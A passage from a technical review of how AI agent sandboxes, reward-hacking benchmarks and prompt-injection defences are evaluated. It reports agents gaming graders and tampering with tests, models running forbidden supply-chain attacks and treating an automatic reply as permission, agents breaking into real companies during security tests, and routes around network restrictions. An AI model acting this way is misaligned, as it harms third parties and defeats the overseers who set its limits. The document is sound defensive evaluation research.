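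| Model | Success lost, all tasks | Success lost, possible tasks | Cost rise, all tasks | Cost rise, possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 | 3.2 | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.7 | 9.7 | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 | 12.2 | 16% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 21% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 33% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 19% | 11% |
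| Claude Opus 5 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 35% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 47% | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 16.5 | 11.8 | 34% | 25% |
| MiniMax M3 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 36% | 5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 167% | 68% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. One pass through the 89 tasks cost $46.20 in the permissive arm and $123.49 under the strictest policy. About 60% of the increase came from the seven impossible tasks, which had cost only $1.28 when they were possible. An agent that keeps trying can solve more tasks, but it also spends more on those with no solution.

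The figures for individual agents appear to use the original graders, even for the 82 possible tasks. Their average success rate is 63.9%, whereas a separate breakdown of the same trials by outcome gives 65.1%. The difference matches the 36 trials that the repaired graders recovered, so the true losses are slightly smaller than those in the table.

Small differences between agents deserve little weight. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on another coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. Boundary-Bench averages three runs, which reduces this variation, but Grok 4.5's 2.4-point loss on the possible tasks is still only six trials out of 246. Davidovich and colleagues present the results as a spread and don't rank the agents.

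### Where the losses occur

Most of the losses came from the 32 tasks whose reference solutions broke, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success on the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. The two groups were about equally difficult in the permissive arm. Costs rose to an average of 2.59 times the permissive level in the first group and 1.14 times in the second.

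Running the reference solutions under the proposed restrictions gives a good idea of where agents will have trouble, and it doesn't require a model. This is probably the most useful result for anyone planning a policy. A company could do the same with the scripts its developers already use to build and test software.

Removing root access causes most of the drop in success. On the possible tasks, average success was 72.5% in the permissive arm, 66.9% without root and 65.1% under the strictest policy, so removing root accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The strictest policy also adds the network list, the read-only folders and further limits on privileges, which together lower success by another 1.8 points.

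The network list might make more tasks fail if a company introduced it alone. An agent without root already can't install most software system-wide, so some of the tasks that the network list would block may have failed before it was added. Testing this would require an arm with the network list and root access, which the design doesn't include.

### How the additional failures happen

The researchers sorted the failed trials by when they ended. Trials that used at least 95% of the allowed time counted as timeouts, and trials with running times in the shortest tenth for their task counted as early stops. All other failures counted as wrong solutions. The percentages below cover the 82 possible tasks and exclude a few technical errors.

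| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Of the additional failures under the strictest policy, about 59% were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that restrictions don't make agents give up more often. Their definition of giving up supports only the narrower claim that agents don't give up quickly, because an agent that spent half an hour on workarounds and then reported that it couldn't finish would count as a wrong solution.

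The researchers chose two tasks to see what the extra effort consisted of, and ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each one 100 times in the permissive arm and 100 times under the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both. Success stayed at about 84% on the task that involves compiling the CompCert compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on the one that involves training an image classifier with the Caffe software. The researchers read all 200 hardened transcripts and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

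Some of the timeouts may be due as much to the limits on time and memory as to the policy. The four agents that use Terminus-2 account for most of the additional timeouts. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that allowing more time closed the gap. If agents using Terminus-2 already run close to the time limit, a modest delay from the policy could turn a success into a timeout.

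Memory could have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores under different resource limits and found that they differed by 6 points between the tightest and the most generous. CompCert was among the tasks that benefited most from extra memory. Boundary-Bench gives every arm the same memory, which makes the comparison fair in that respect, but agents that have to build tools from source may need more. The same policy might hinder them less if they had it.

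Terminal-Bench recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, partly to reduce timeouts. Testers who add restrictions to that version should repeat the calibration under the strictest policy, because an agent without root may struggle to stay within limits that are generous for an agent with root.

### Swapping the harnesses

GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and Grok 4.5 the largest. Davidovich and colleagues ran both models in both harnesses to find out whether the difference was due to the models or to their harnesses.

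| Model | Harness | Permissive | Strictest | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 | 26% |
| Grok 4.5 | Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | 13.9 | 18% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 9% |

Grok 4.5 was the more expensive model in both harnesses, so Grok Build alone doesn't explain its higher cost. But under the tighter policy it lost about twice as many points in Codex as in Grok Build, so a company running it in Codex couldn't count on the small loss seen in Grok Build.

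A loss in percentage points can mislead. Luna lost half as many points in Grok Build as in Codex, but only because it had half as many successes to begin with. Its cost in Grok Build fell from $12.85 to $10.26 under the strictest policy, but this was not a gain in efficiency, because the agent was completing about a quarter of the tasks.

### Counting the denials

Boundary-Bench counts denials recorded in the logs of the proxy, the firewall and `sudo`, the command that ordinary users run to request root powers. It also counts those shown by error messages in the transcript, such as a refused connection or a failed attempt to write to a read-only folder. A denied operation counts once, even if it prints the same error several times or appears in both a log and the transcript. Each new attempt counts separately, including those an installer makes automatically. The counting program has no access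 to the trial's pass or fail result.

Long transcripts were often incomplete because they exceeded a storage limit. The researchers counted denials only in complete transcripts, which left 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strictest policy. About a third of those (675) had at least one denial.

| Type of denial | Denials | Share of denials | Trials affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 90.5% | 500 |
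| Privileges | 392 | 6.8% | 283 |
| Files | 158 | 2.7% | 158 |
| Total | 5,800 | 100% | 675 |

Some trials had more than one type of denial, so the counts of affected trials for each type add up to more than 675. Network denials were so numerous mainly because agents retried destinations the proxy had already blocked. The researchers estimate that these retries made up 62% of all network denials, and one trial had 171 network denials. Privilege denials were far fewer but affected more tasks, 60 compared with 55 for network denials.

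Each affected trial had exactly one file denial, which is suspiciously regular. Agents may have stopped after the first read-only error, as the researchers believe, but merging repeated error messages could also have hidden later attempts. Distinguishing these explanations would require recording system calls.

The share of incomplete records was about the same under all three policies, at 35% to 36%, so leaving them out shouldn't distort comparisons between policies. Comparisons between agents are less reliable because only 213 of Grok 4.5's 801 trials had complete records. Agents may also have struggled most in the trials whose long transcripts are missing.

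These counts don't measure how much each restriction reduces success. Network denials make up nine-tenths of the total, but the network list was part of a step that lowered the success rate by 1.8 points. On the 32 tasks with broken reference solutions, failed trials had 2.7 times as many denials as successful ones, but on the 50 unaffected tasks, successful trials had more. Harder tasks may also produce more denials and more failures, even if the denials don't cause the failures.

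### Refusals by the model's provider

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety filters sometimes refused a request before the sandbox was involved. These refusals affected 98 trials and five of the 12 agents. Davidovich and colleagues kept the trials in the results because a company using the same services would get the same refusals.

The consequences depended on the harness and the provider. The filters flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 trials, but Codex reconnected and tried again, and 25 of those trials ran to completion. Every refusal by an Anthropic model ended the trial. When filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic by default has Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. This happened for 29.9% of Fable 5's requests, so the results for Fable 5 come from a mixture of two models.

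Refusals didn't increase with the strictness of the policy. They affected 28 trials in the permissive arm, 41 in the arm without root and 29 under the strictest policy. In the permissive arm, they lowered no agent's score by more than 2.2 points. All 98 affected trials came from 16 tasks. The task with the most was vulnerable-secret, where both companies' filters intervened in every arm.

Those numbers are small because most of Terminal-Bench doesn't involve security. A test built around stealing credentials would probably trigger the provider's filters far more often. If testers counted the refused trials as runs without an attack, the filters would make the sandbox look more secure than it is.

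### From a performance test to a security test

Davidovich and colleagues state that they measure how much the restrictions hinder agents' work, not how well they work as security. Nobody in Boundary-Bench tries to steal anything, and nothing is planted for an agent to steal. Many of the denials stopped agents from downloading software or changing system folders during legitimate work. The results would look much the same even if the restrictions couldn't stop any attacks.

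The strictest policy also leaves openings that this kind of test can't detect. It doesn't restrict reading, so an agent could open any credential its account has permission to read. The permitted domains include GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage, where an attacker might be able to send data. The audit suggests that the domain restrictions are easy to work around. The researchers blocked 21 domains that the reference solutions use, but the network rules alone made only the count-dataset-tokens task impossible. For every other task, a solution could get equivalent material from a permitted site.

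A policy that stops agents from completing much of their ordinary work isn't necessarily secure. *Ajar* (2026) ran several defences on 97 ordinary tasks and separately measured how much unnecessary access each one left open. Two defences left almost the same amount open but differed by 37 percentage points in how much ordinary work they let agents complete.

A change that restores useful work can also let attacks through, so the restored work alone is not enough reason to approve it. Singh and Srinivasa tested a sandbox with no network, in which agents completed six of eight ordinary runs. They then added a service outside the sandbox that sent requests to an approved destination on the agent's behalf. The legitimate uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an upload, which a performance test alone would have missed.

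To turn Boundary-Bench into a security test, the researchers would need to add:

- a threat statement that says what counts as harm
- a planted credential and a reason to misuse it, such as a hostile comment in a project file
- a rule against reading the credential, with a control that enforces it
- the same independent recorder in every arm, so that attempts in the permissive arm are visible
- a check of what each outside server received
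- arms that add or remove one restriction at a time.

The test should keep the ordinary tasks, but in a separate part. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) separates them by building a security suite from cases where the policy should act. Such a suite estimates how well the policy works when something goes wrong, but not how often it would intervene in normal use. The Terminal-Bench tasks come closer to measuring that.

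The security part should report harm by run as well as by operation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which blocking individual unsafe actions didn't make the completed tasks correspondingly safe, because agents looked for other ways to reach the same goal. Nobody has independently replicated that study, but the agents in Boundary-Bench were good at finding other ways to install software, and a hijacked agent might be as persistent in trying to send out a key.

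Even at Boundary-Bench's scale, a hostile comment might produce too few attempts to test the controls. If it led one agent to try to steal the credential in 5% of its 267 trials under the strictest policy, there would be about 13 attempts. If the controls stopped all of them and the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed, would still be about 21%.

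## Agents under attack or tempted to cheat

To measure harm, a test has to give the agent a reason to do something forbidden. Researchers usually leave a shortcut in the task or plant hostile instructions to do something the user never requested.

### A benchmark with shortcuts

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares how often agents do this in an ordinary test environment and in a hardened one. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding datasets, and every task has an honest solution. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked in a sandbox without network access. Their system prompt didn't mention monitoring or cheating.

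Each run gets two scores. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct output, and fixed rules search the log of commands and file operations for exploits. A run can produce the correct output and still contain an exploit, which a single pass rate would hide. The rules sort exploits into six categories: tampering with the test, using leaked answers, skipping required steps, gaming the output checks, tailoring the work to visible tests, and disrupting the scoring.

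In the baseline environment, the grading scripts sit in the agent's workspace, and information about the task's answers may be stored beside the input files. Thaman chose this arrangement because it is common. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, also keeps test files where the agent can read them. A realistic baseline shows what a typical evaluation team would gain from hardening, while almost any restriction would look effective against an unusually weak one. Thaman reports adding no exploits on purpose, but the harness places decoys in the baseline workspace, and the hardened environment removes them. If any of the recorded exploits used a decoy, the baseline was somewhat more tempting than a typical environment.

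The hardened environment makes four changes, which Thaman also tested one at a time:

| Environment | What changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | Files the task doesn't need are absent | 4.1% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | File names vary, or a random code has to pass through every step | 5.2% |
| Hardened boundaries | Task and harness files are write-protected, and the grader rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
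| Step verification | The grader checks that the agent performed each step | 4.4% |
| All four changes | | 0.8% |

Thaman's full set of restrictions lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6). Task success was 83.2% in the baseline and 82.8% in the hardened environment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Boundary-Bench, by contrast, every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy. Thaman's restrictions probably affected task success so little because they mostly removed things that agents didn't need for honest work.

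The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 points that could be removed, so the changes must prevent some of the same exploits. If each change removed the same share of the remaining exploits as it did alone, the combined rate would be about 1.3%, not far from the observed 0.8%.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats one model's attempts at similar tasks as independent. The baseline rate is also hard to reconstruct. Thaman describes it as an average over all models and tasks, but the published rates for the 13 models average only about 4.6%. The gap might come from including harder tasks or longer chains, but the paper doesn't explain it.

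A third uncertainty is that the rules may have missed some exploits. Thaman manually checked 50 runs in which the rules had recorded no exploit and found no exploits. But the true share of such runs with a missed exploit could still be as high as 5.8% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), several times the hardened rate of 0.8%. The audit is evidence that the rules work reasonably well, but it is too small to confirm a rate that low.

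### Opportunity and inclination

Removing a file that contains answers takes away an opportunity to cheat. Write-protecting a file does too, although the agent can still try to change it. Step verification and random codes are harder to classify. They make forged work fail, but they may also show the agent that somebody will check. An agent that notices this might do the work honestly even where forgery would still have succeeded. That would be a benefit, but another model might not react the same way.

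The exploit rate partly measures *a* from the earlier formula, the share of runs with an attempt, and partly *h*, the share that end in harm. The rules count a write to a protected file as tampering even if the write fails. They count a leak only when the agent reads the leaked information, and they exempt ordinary directory listings. Once the answer file is gone, an agent that looked for it may get the same record as one that never looked. Logging searches for the missing file as attempts would distinguish these agents.

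Thaman proposes that agents take shortcuts when these are simpler than honest work. The benchmark tests this with harder versions of the tasks, which keep the same shortcuts but require more honest work. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from zero to 1.8%, although the second increase could be chance. Rates also jumped when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents are more inclined to cheat when they can't verify their own work.

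Boundary-Bench showed that removing root access or blocking the usual download sites makes honest work longer. If Thaman is right, agents could then try more often to use any shortcut the sandbox leaves open. Neither study measured this directly, but a test could do so by including the same shortcut in both the permissive and hardened sandboxes.

The newest models Thaman tested are from 2025, but newer ones also cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by doing something that the instructions forbid or that lies outside the permitted scope. The rate of attempts was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks are too different from Thaman's for a direct comparison, and the evaluations had no hardened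 arm. Still, at Sol's rate, 100 runs would include about 13 with an attempt, enough to begin testing a control.

### Measuring prompt injection

Many tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the agent reads) follow the pattern of *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and an office workspace. It combines the users' tasks with attackers' goals and reports three figures:

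- **Utility without attack** is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no hostile text.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of those pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The attack success rate is *h* for a particular set of attacks, so it depends on both the agent's behaviour and the controls. It can also be low because the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded against the model Command-R+ in 0.95% of cases, but it completed only 25.4% of ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69.0% and had an attack success rate of 47.7%. Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o but had an attack success rate of 11.3%, so capability doesn't fully explain the differences.

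Utility under attack is a separate figure because hostile text can disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. Utility can also fall because a defence stops the agent as soon as it detects an attack.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, used this pattern to test a framework called AgentSandbox. Despite its name, it works mainly by controlling information. A permanent agent holds the user's personal data, while a temporary agent does each task with only the data it needs. Filters check what passes between them and the outside world. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over the four settings:

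| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stopping when a detector finds an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

AgentSandbox lowered the average attack success rate by about 40 percentage points, from 44.35% without a defense. The paper's text lists the undefended rate as 58.84%, which would make the drop about 54 points, but that figure is the average utility under attack.

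Attacks succeeded only slightly more often with the detector than with AgentSandbox, but agents using the detector completed less than a fifth of their tasks under attack. AgentSandbox clearly did better in this test, but the three figures don't show why. Its filters may have removed the hostile text before the agent read it, the agent may have had no personal data worth stealing, or a policy may have blocked the final action. A log of what the temporary agent received and tried to do would distinguish these explanations.

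### Defences that also stop useful work

CaMeL and Progent put more of the defence in software outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the policy before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering or prompt-based defences, with a modest loss of useful work.

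*Progent* (2025) limits which tools an agent may use. It combines general rules with rules that a language model writes for the task and updates as the work proceeds. For example, the general rules always allow certain tools that only read non-sensitive information. The original tests used GPT-4o. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hand-written rules, and no attacks succeeded. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% without a defence.

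Those results depend on the kind of work in AgentDojo. In most of its tasks, an agent can plan every step as soon as it reads the request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, with 560 task-and-attack pairs. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in, so a defence can't do well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

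With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

CaMeL scored perfectly on security but completed no tasks. It fixes its plan before the agent sees anything unexpected, so it couldn't finish work that required a new plan. Progent had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed. PIGuard, which scans incoming text for injections, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Like CaMeL, DRIFT starts with a plan, but it can revise that plan, and it preserved about half of the useful work.

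Much of the fall in attack success may have occurred because agents stopped before the hostile text could affect them. If Progent blocks an agent on its second step, the agent can't obey a message it would have read on its sixth. Testers should record whether the agent received the hostile text, and report the attack success rate separately for runs in which it did. In the bug-fixing example, they would record whether the agent opened the file with the hostile comment.

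Li and colleagues' benchmark is probably close to a worst case for CaMeL, since every task requires a change of plan, which CaMeL can't make. AgentDojo is close to a best case. A company choosing a defence needs to know how much of its own work requires such changes. Li and colleagues also prompted agents to complete tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped and waited. In a product where a user can answer, agents might complete more work and refuse more attacks.

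### When the model ignores the attack

Current models often resist the standard attacks without any outside defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. In its AgentDojo test, two 2026 models each faced 20 banking attacks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. The attack success rate was also zero with the gateway, but there was no room for improvement.

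The gateway blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, so the agents weren't ignoring the hostile text entirely. Counting only successful attacks would have hidden this. The gateway also lowered utility without attack from 100% to 80% by blocking one legitimate payment to a new recipient. That one payment lowered utility by 20 points implies that there were only about five tasks, so the result is a rough estimate of how much utility the gateway removes.

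Some of the resistance may come from familiarity with the attack text. Li and colleagues mainly studied older models because newer ones have probably encountered the standard text in training. A model might recognise that text and still obey the same request in different words. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences can also look stronger against fixed attacks than against attackers who adapt.

Other tests of recent models have produced much higher rates. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used a different attack on 27 of AgentDojo's injection tasks. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku together, the attack success rate was 47.3% without a defence and 2.5% with one. For Grok-4, it fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%. The paper treats this as an anomaly, but it deserves more attention. The large difference in success rates with the defence in place suggests that the models attempted different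 operations or that the defence relied partly on the model instead of blocking the same operations for every model.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes Astra less useful for testing the sandbox, because it should follow fewer hostile instructions that the controls would then have to stop. Muruaga cites a competition in which 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Showing with 95% confidence that the controls let through fewer than 5% of attempts requires about 60 independent attempts, all of them stopped. If the bug-fixing agent follows the hostile comment in 0.5% of runs, collecting those attempts would take about 12,000 runs.

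A defence can make an agent less useful even when few attacks would succeed without it. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence. Adding PIGuard lowered that rate to zero, but utility without attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### An agent that always obeys

Testers can write a script that performs the attacker's action in every run, without waiting for a model to be deceived, and observe whether the control stops it. Every run then includes an attempt (*a* = 100%), so the share of runs that end in harm equals *s*, the share of attempts that succeed.

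Muruaga used this method to test a control called the Agentic Principal Chain, which runs outside the model and checks each tool call against the user's task and the agent's earlier actions. For example, it can allow an agent to read a confidential document or send an external email, but not both in one session.

The procedure keeps part of the ordinary agent run:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts an AgentDojo task and makes its first legitimate tool call.
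2. A script inserts the tool call that the attacker wants, whatever the model would have done.
3. The call goes through the control in one arm and runs without it in the other.
4. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

This differs from replaying a recorded run, because the model still performs the ordinary task. It also tests the control in a session that already has some history, which a simple probe wouldn't do. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the results were:

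| Attacker's goal | Success without the control | Success with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Make an unwanted change | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Even with a script that always obeys, some attacks failed without the control. For instance, the inserted call might run before the agent had found the data the attacker wanted. In the Slack setting, the attempt to remove a user failed every time in both arms, so it provides no evidence about the control. Excluding those cases changes the deletion rates to 48.8% without the control and 5.0% with it.

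Eighteen attacks got past the control, and their causes are more useful than the overall rate. In 14 cases, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task, such as adding an event to a calendar, so the control couldn't tell the two apart. In the other four, the policy had no rule against reading something and then deleting it. The missing rule is easy to add, but distinguishing between actions of the same type requires the control to examine the details of each one.

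Another of Muruaga's tests shows how much protection depends on a complete set of rules. It used InjecAgent, a benchmark that scripts the agent's earlier steps, so it needed no live model. With all the rules in place, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. Removing a single rule raised the success rate to 39.9%. Muruaga wrote rules for each benchmark setting, so the result shows that those rules cover the benchmark's attacks. A company's own rules might have gaps that the benchmark doesn't reveal.

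To measure how much useful work the control prevents, which the scripted attacks can't show, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without forcing it to misbehave. Its task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower under the strict settings, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve certain actions.

In the bug-fixing test, the script could wait until the agent opens its first project file, then read the planted credential and send it to the outside server. Running the script in both arms would test the controls hundreds of times without needing a model that obeys the comment. Ordinary runs would still be needed to estimate how often a live agent obeys. If the agent obeys in 2% of ordinary runs and the script succeeds in 10% of scripted runs, the expected rate of harm is 0.2%.

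That estimate will be too low if a live agent finds routes that the script doesn't try. Muruaga's script runs a fixed attack and doesn't adapt when it is denied. A better script for the running example would try the outside server first, then the package mirror, then any other route on the testers' list.

### When an agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It can distort any evaluation, but it is especially misleading in a comparison if the model is more suspicious in one arm than the other.

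Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden operation in 40% of runs when it suspects nothing, and in 10% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of permissive runs and 60% of hardened ones, the attempt rates will be 34% and 22%. This 12-point difference would appear even if the hardened sandbox enforced no restrictions. Suspicion could also raise the attempt rate, since an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated might decide that a forbidden action would do no harm.

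Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an attempt to remove signs of testing from evaluations of Chrome's browsing agent. Google built simulated versions of websites so that the agent could click, type and make purchases without affecting real services. Its engineers found several things that could reveal the simulation:

| Sign of a test | How Google removes it |
|---|---|
| A web address that contains words such as "sandbox" or "evals" | The agent visits the real address, and a local proxy supplies the simulated site |
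| A warning that the site's security certificate is invalid | The proxy creates a certificate that the test browser trusts |
| A static or half-finished website | Other agents build the site, use it as a visitor would, and report faults for repair |

Google can also place hostile text anywhere in a simulated site, and every run starts from the same clean state. The account is descriptive, so it's hard to know how much each change reduces an agent's suspicion. Some signs of the simulation may remain. For example, a coding agent with a command line could inspect the certificate, which a browsing agent would probably have no reason to do, and notice an unfamiliar issuer.

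The same approach would help in the bug-fixing test. As in log-only mode, both arms would use the same proxy, but here it would connect the agent to simulated websites with realistic names and working certificates. If the permissive arm used the real internet and the hardened arm had a few crude test servers, the testers couldn't tell whether the agent was responding to the restrictions or to the difference in realism.

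Thaman's comparison could have a milder form of this problem. Neither arm's system prompt mentions evaluation, but the hardened arm may require proof that the agent performed each step. An agent could take that as a sign of a test and behave more honestly. Thaman didn't study evaluation awareness, so its share of the 5.7-point reduction is unknown.

Testers can search transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare how often they appear in each arm, but their absence is weak evidence that a model didn't suspect a test. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found no explicit justification in 28% of exploit episodes, and a model may likewise suspect a test without mentioning it.

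### The same environment with different models

A test can also keep the environment fixed and change the model. In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated security test in which some models attacked software outside the permitted scope. These were supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this activity.

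The simulation had no internet connection, whereas OpenAI says agents had live access in AISI's July runs. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Knowing about those failures may have made the forbidden route more attractive than it would be at the start of a new task. Starting from this point is a sensible way to study rare behaviour, but the 29.2% shouldn't be read as the rate in ordinary use.

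These percentages count only completed attacks, so GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it never attempted one or that its attempts failed.

The harness may also have affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The other two models never asked, so a reply that refused permission might have lowered only Astra's rate and narrowed the difference between the models.

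AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. AISI nevertheless thinks Astra could attempt something similar outside a simulation.

A different environment reversed the ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different goals and opportunities. A published rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model that will try to get past a sandbox's restrictions. A few pilot runs in the permissive arm would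 be more informative.

Changing the model can also affect *s*, because a more capable agent may defeat a control that stopped an earlier one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which AISI asked agents to gain control of a protected research domain. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, so a tester who used only Sol would have seen every attack blocked, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

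The network was easier to attack than AISI intended, because a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. It also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that these models could defeat any well-protected company. But it shows how quickly a record of blocked attacks can go out of date. Rerunning old attack scripts wouldn't reveal the change, since they contain only methods that earlier models or testers had found. The hardened arm needs new live runs whenever a more capable model becomes available.

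## Tests in which agents reached systems outside the sandbox

In the summer of 2026, AISI and several AI companies disclosed that agents in security evaluations had acted on real systems belonging to other people. These evaluations contained errors that would ruin a comparison of two sandboxes, although the evaluations themselves weren't comparisons of this kind.

### "Isolated" machines with internet access

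Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The evaluation company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

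In four of the six runs, Claude attacked the same real company, whose website used the fictional target's name. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, Claude published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

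Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, also after a prompt that ruled out internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar breach. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to one underlying issue, which makes them evidence of one fault at one supplier rather than of three companies independently failing to isolate their tests.

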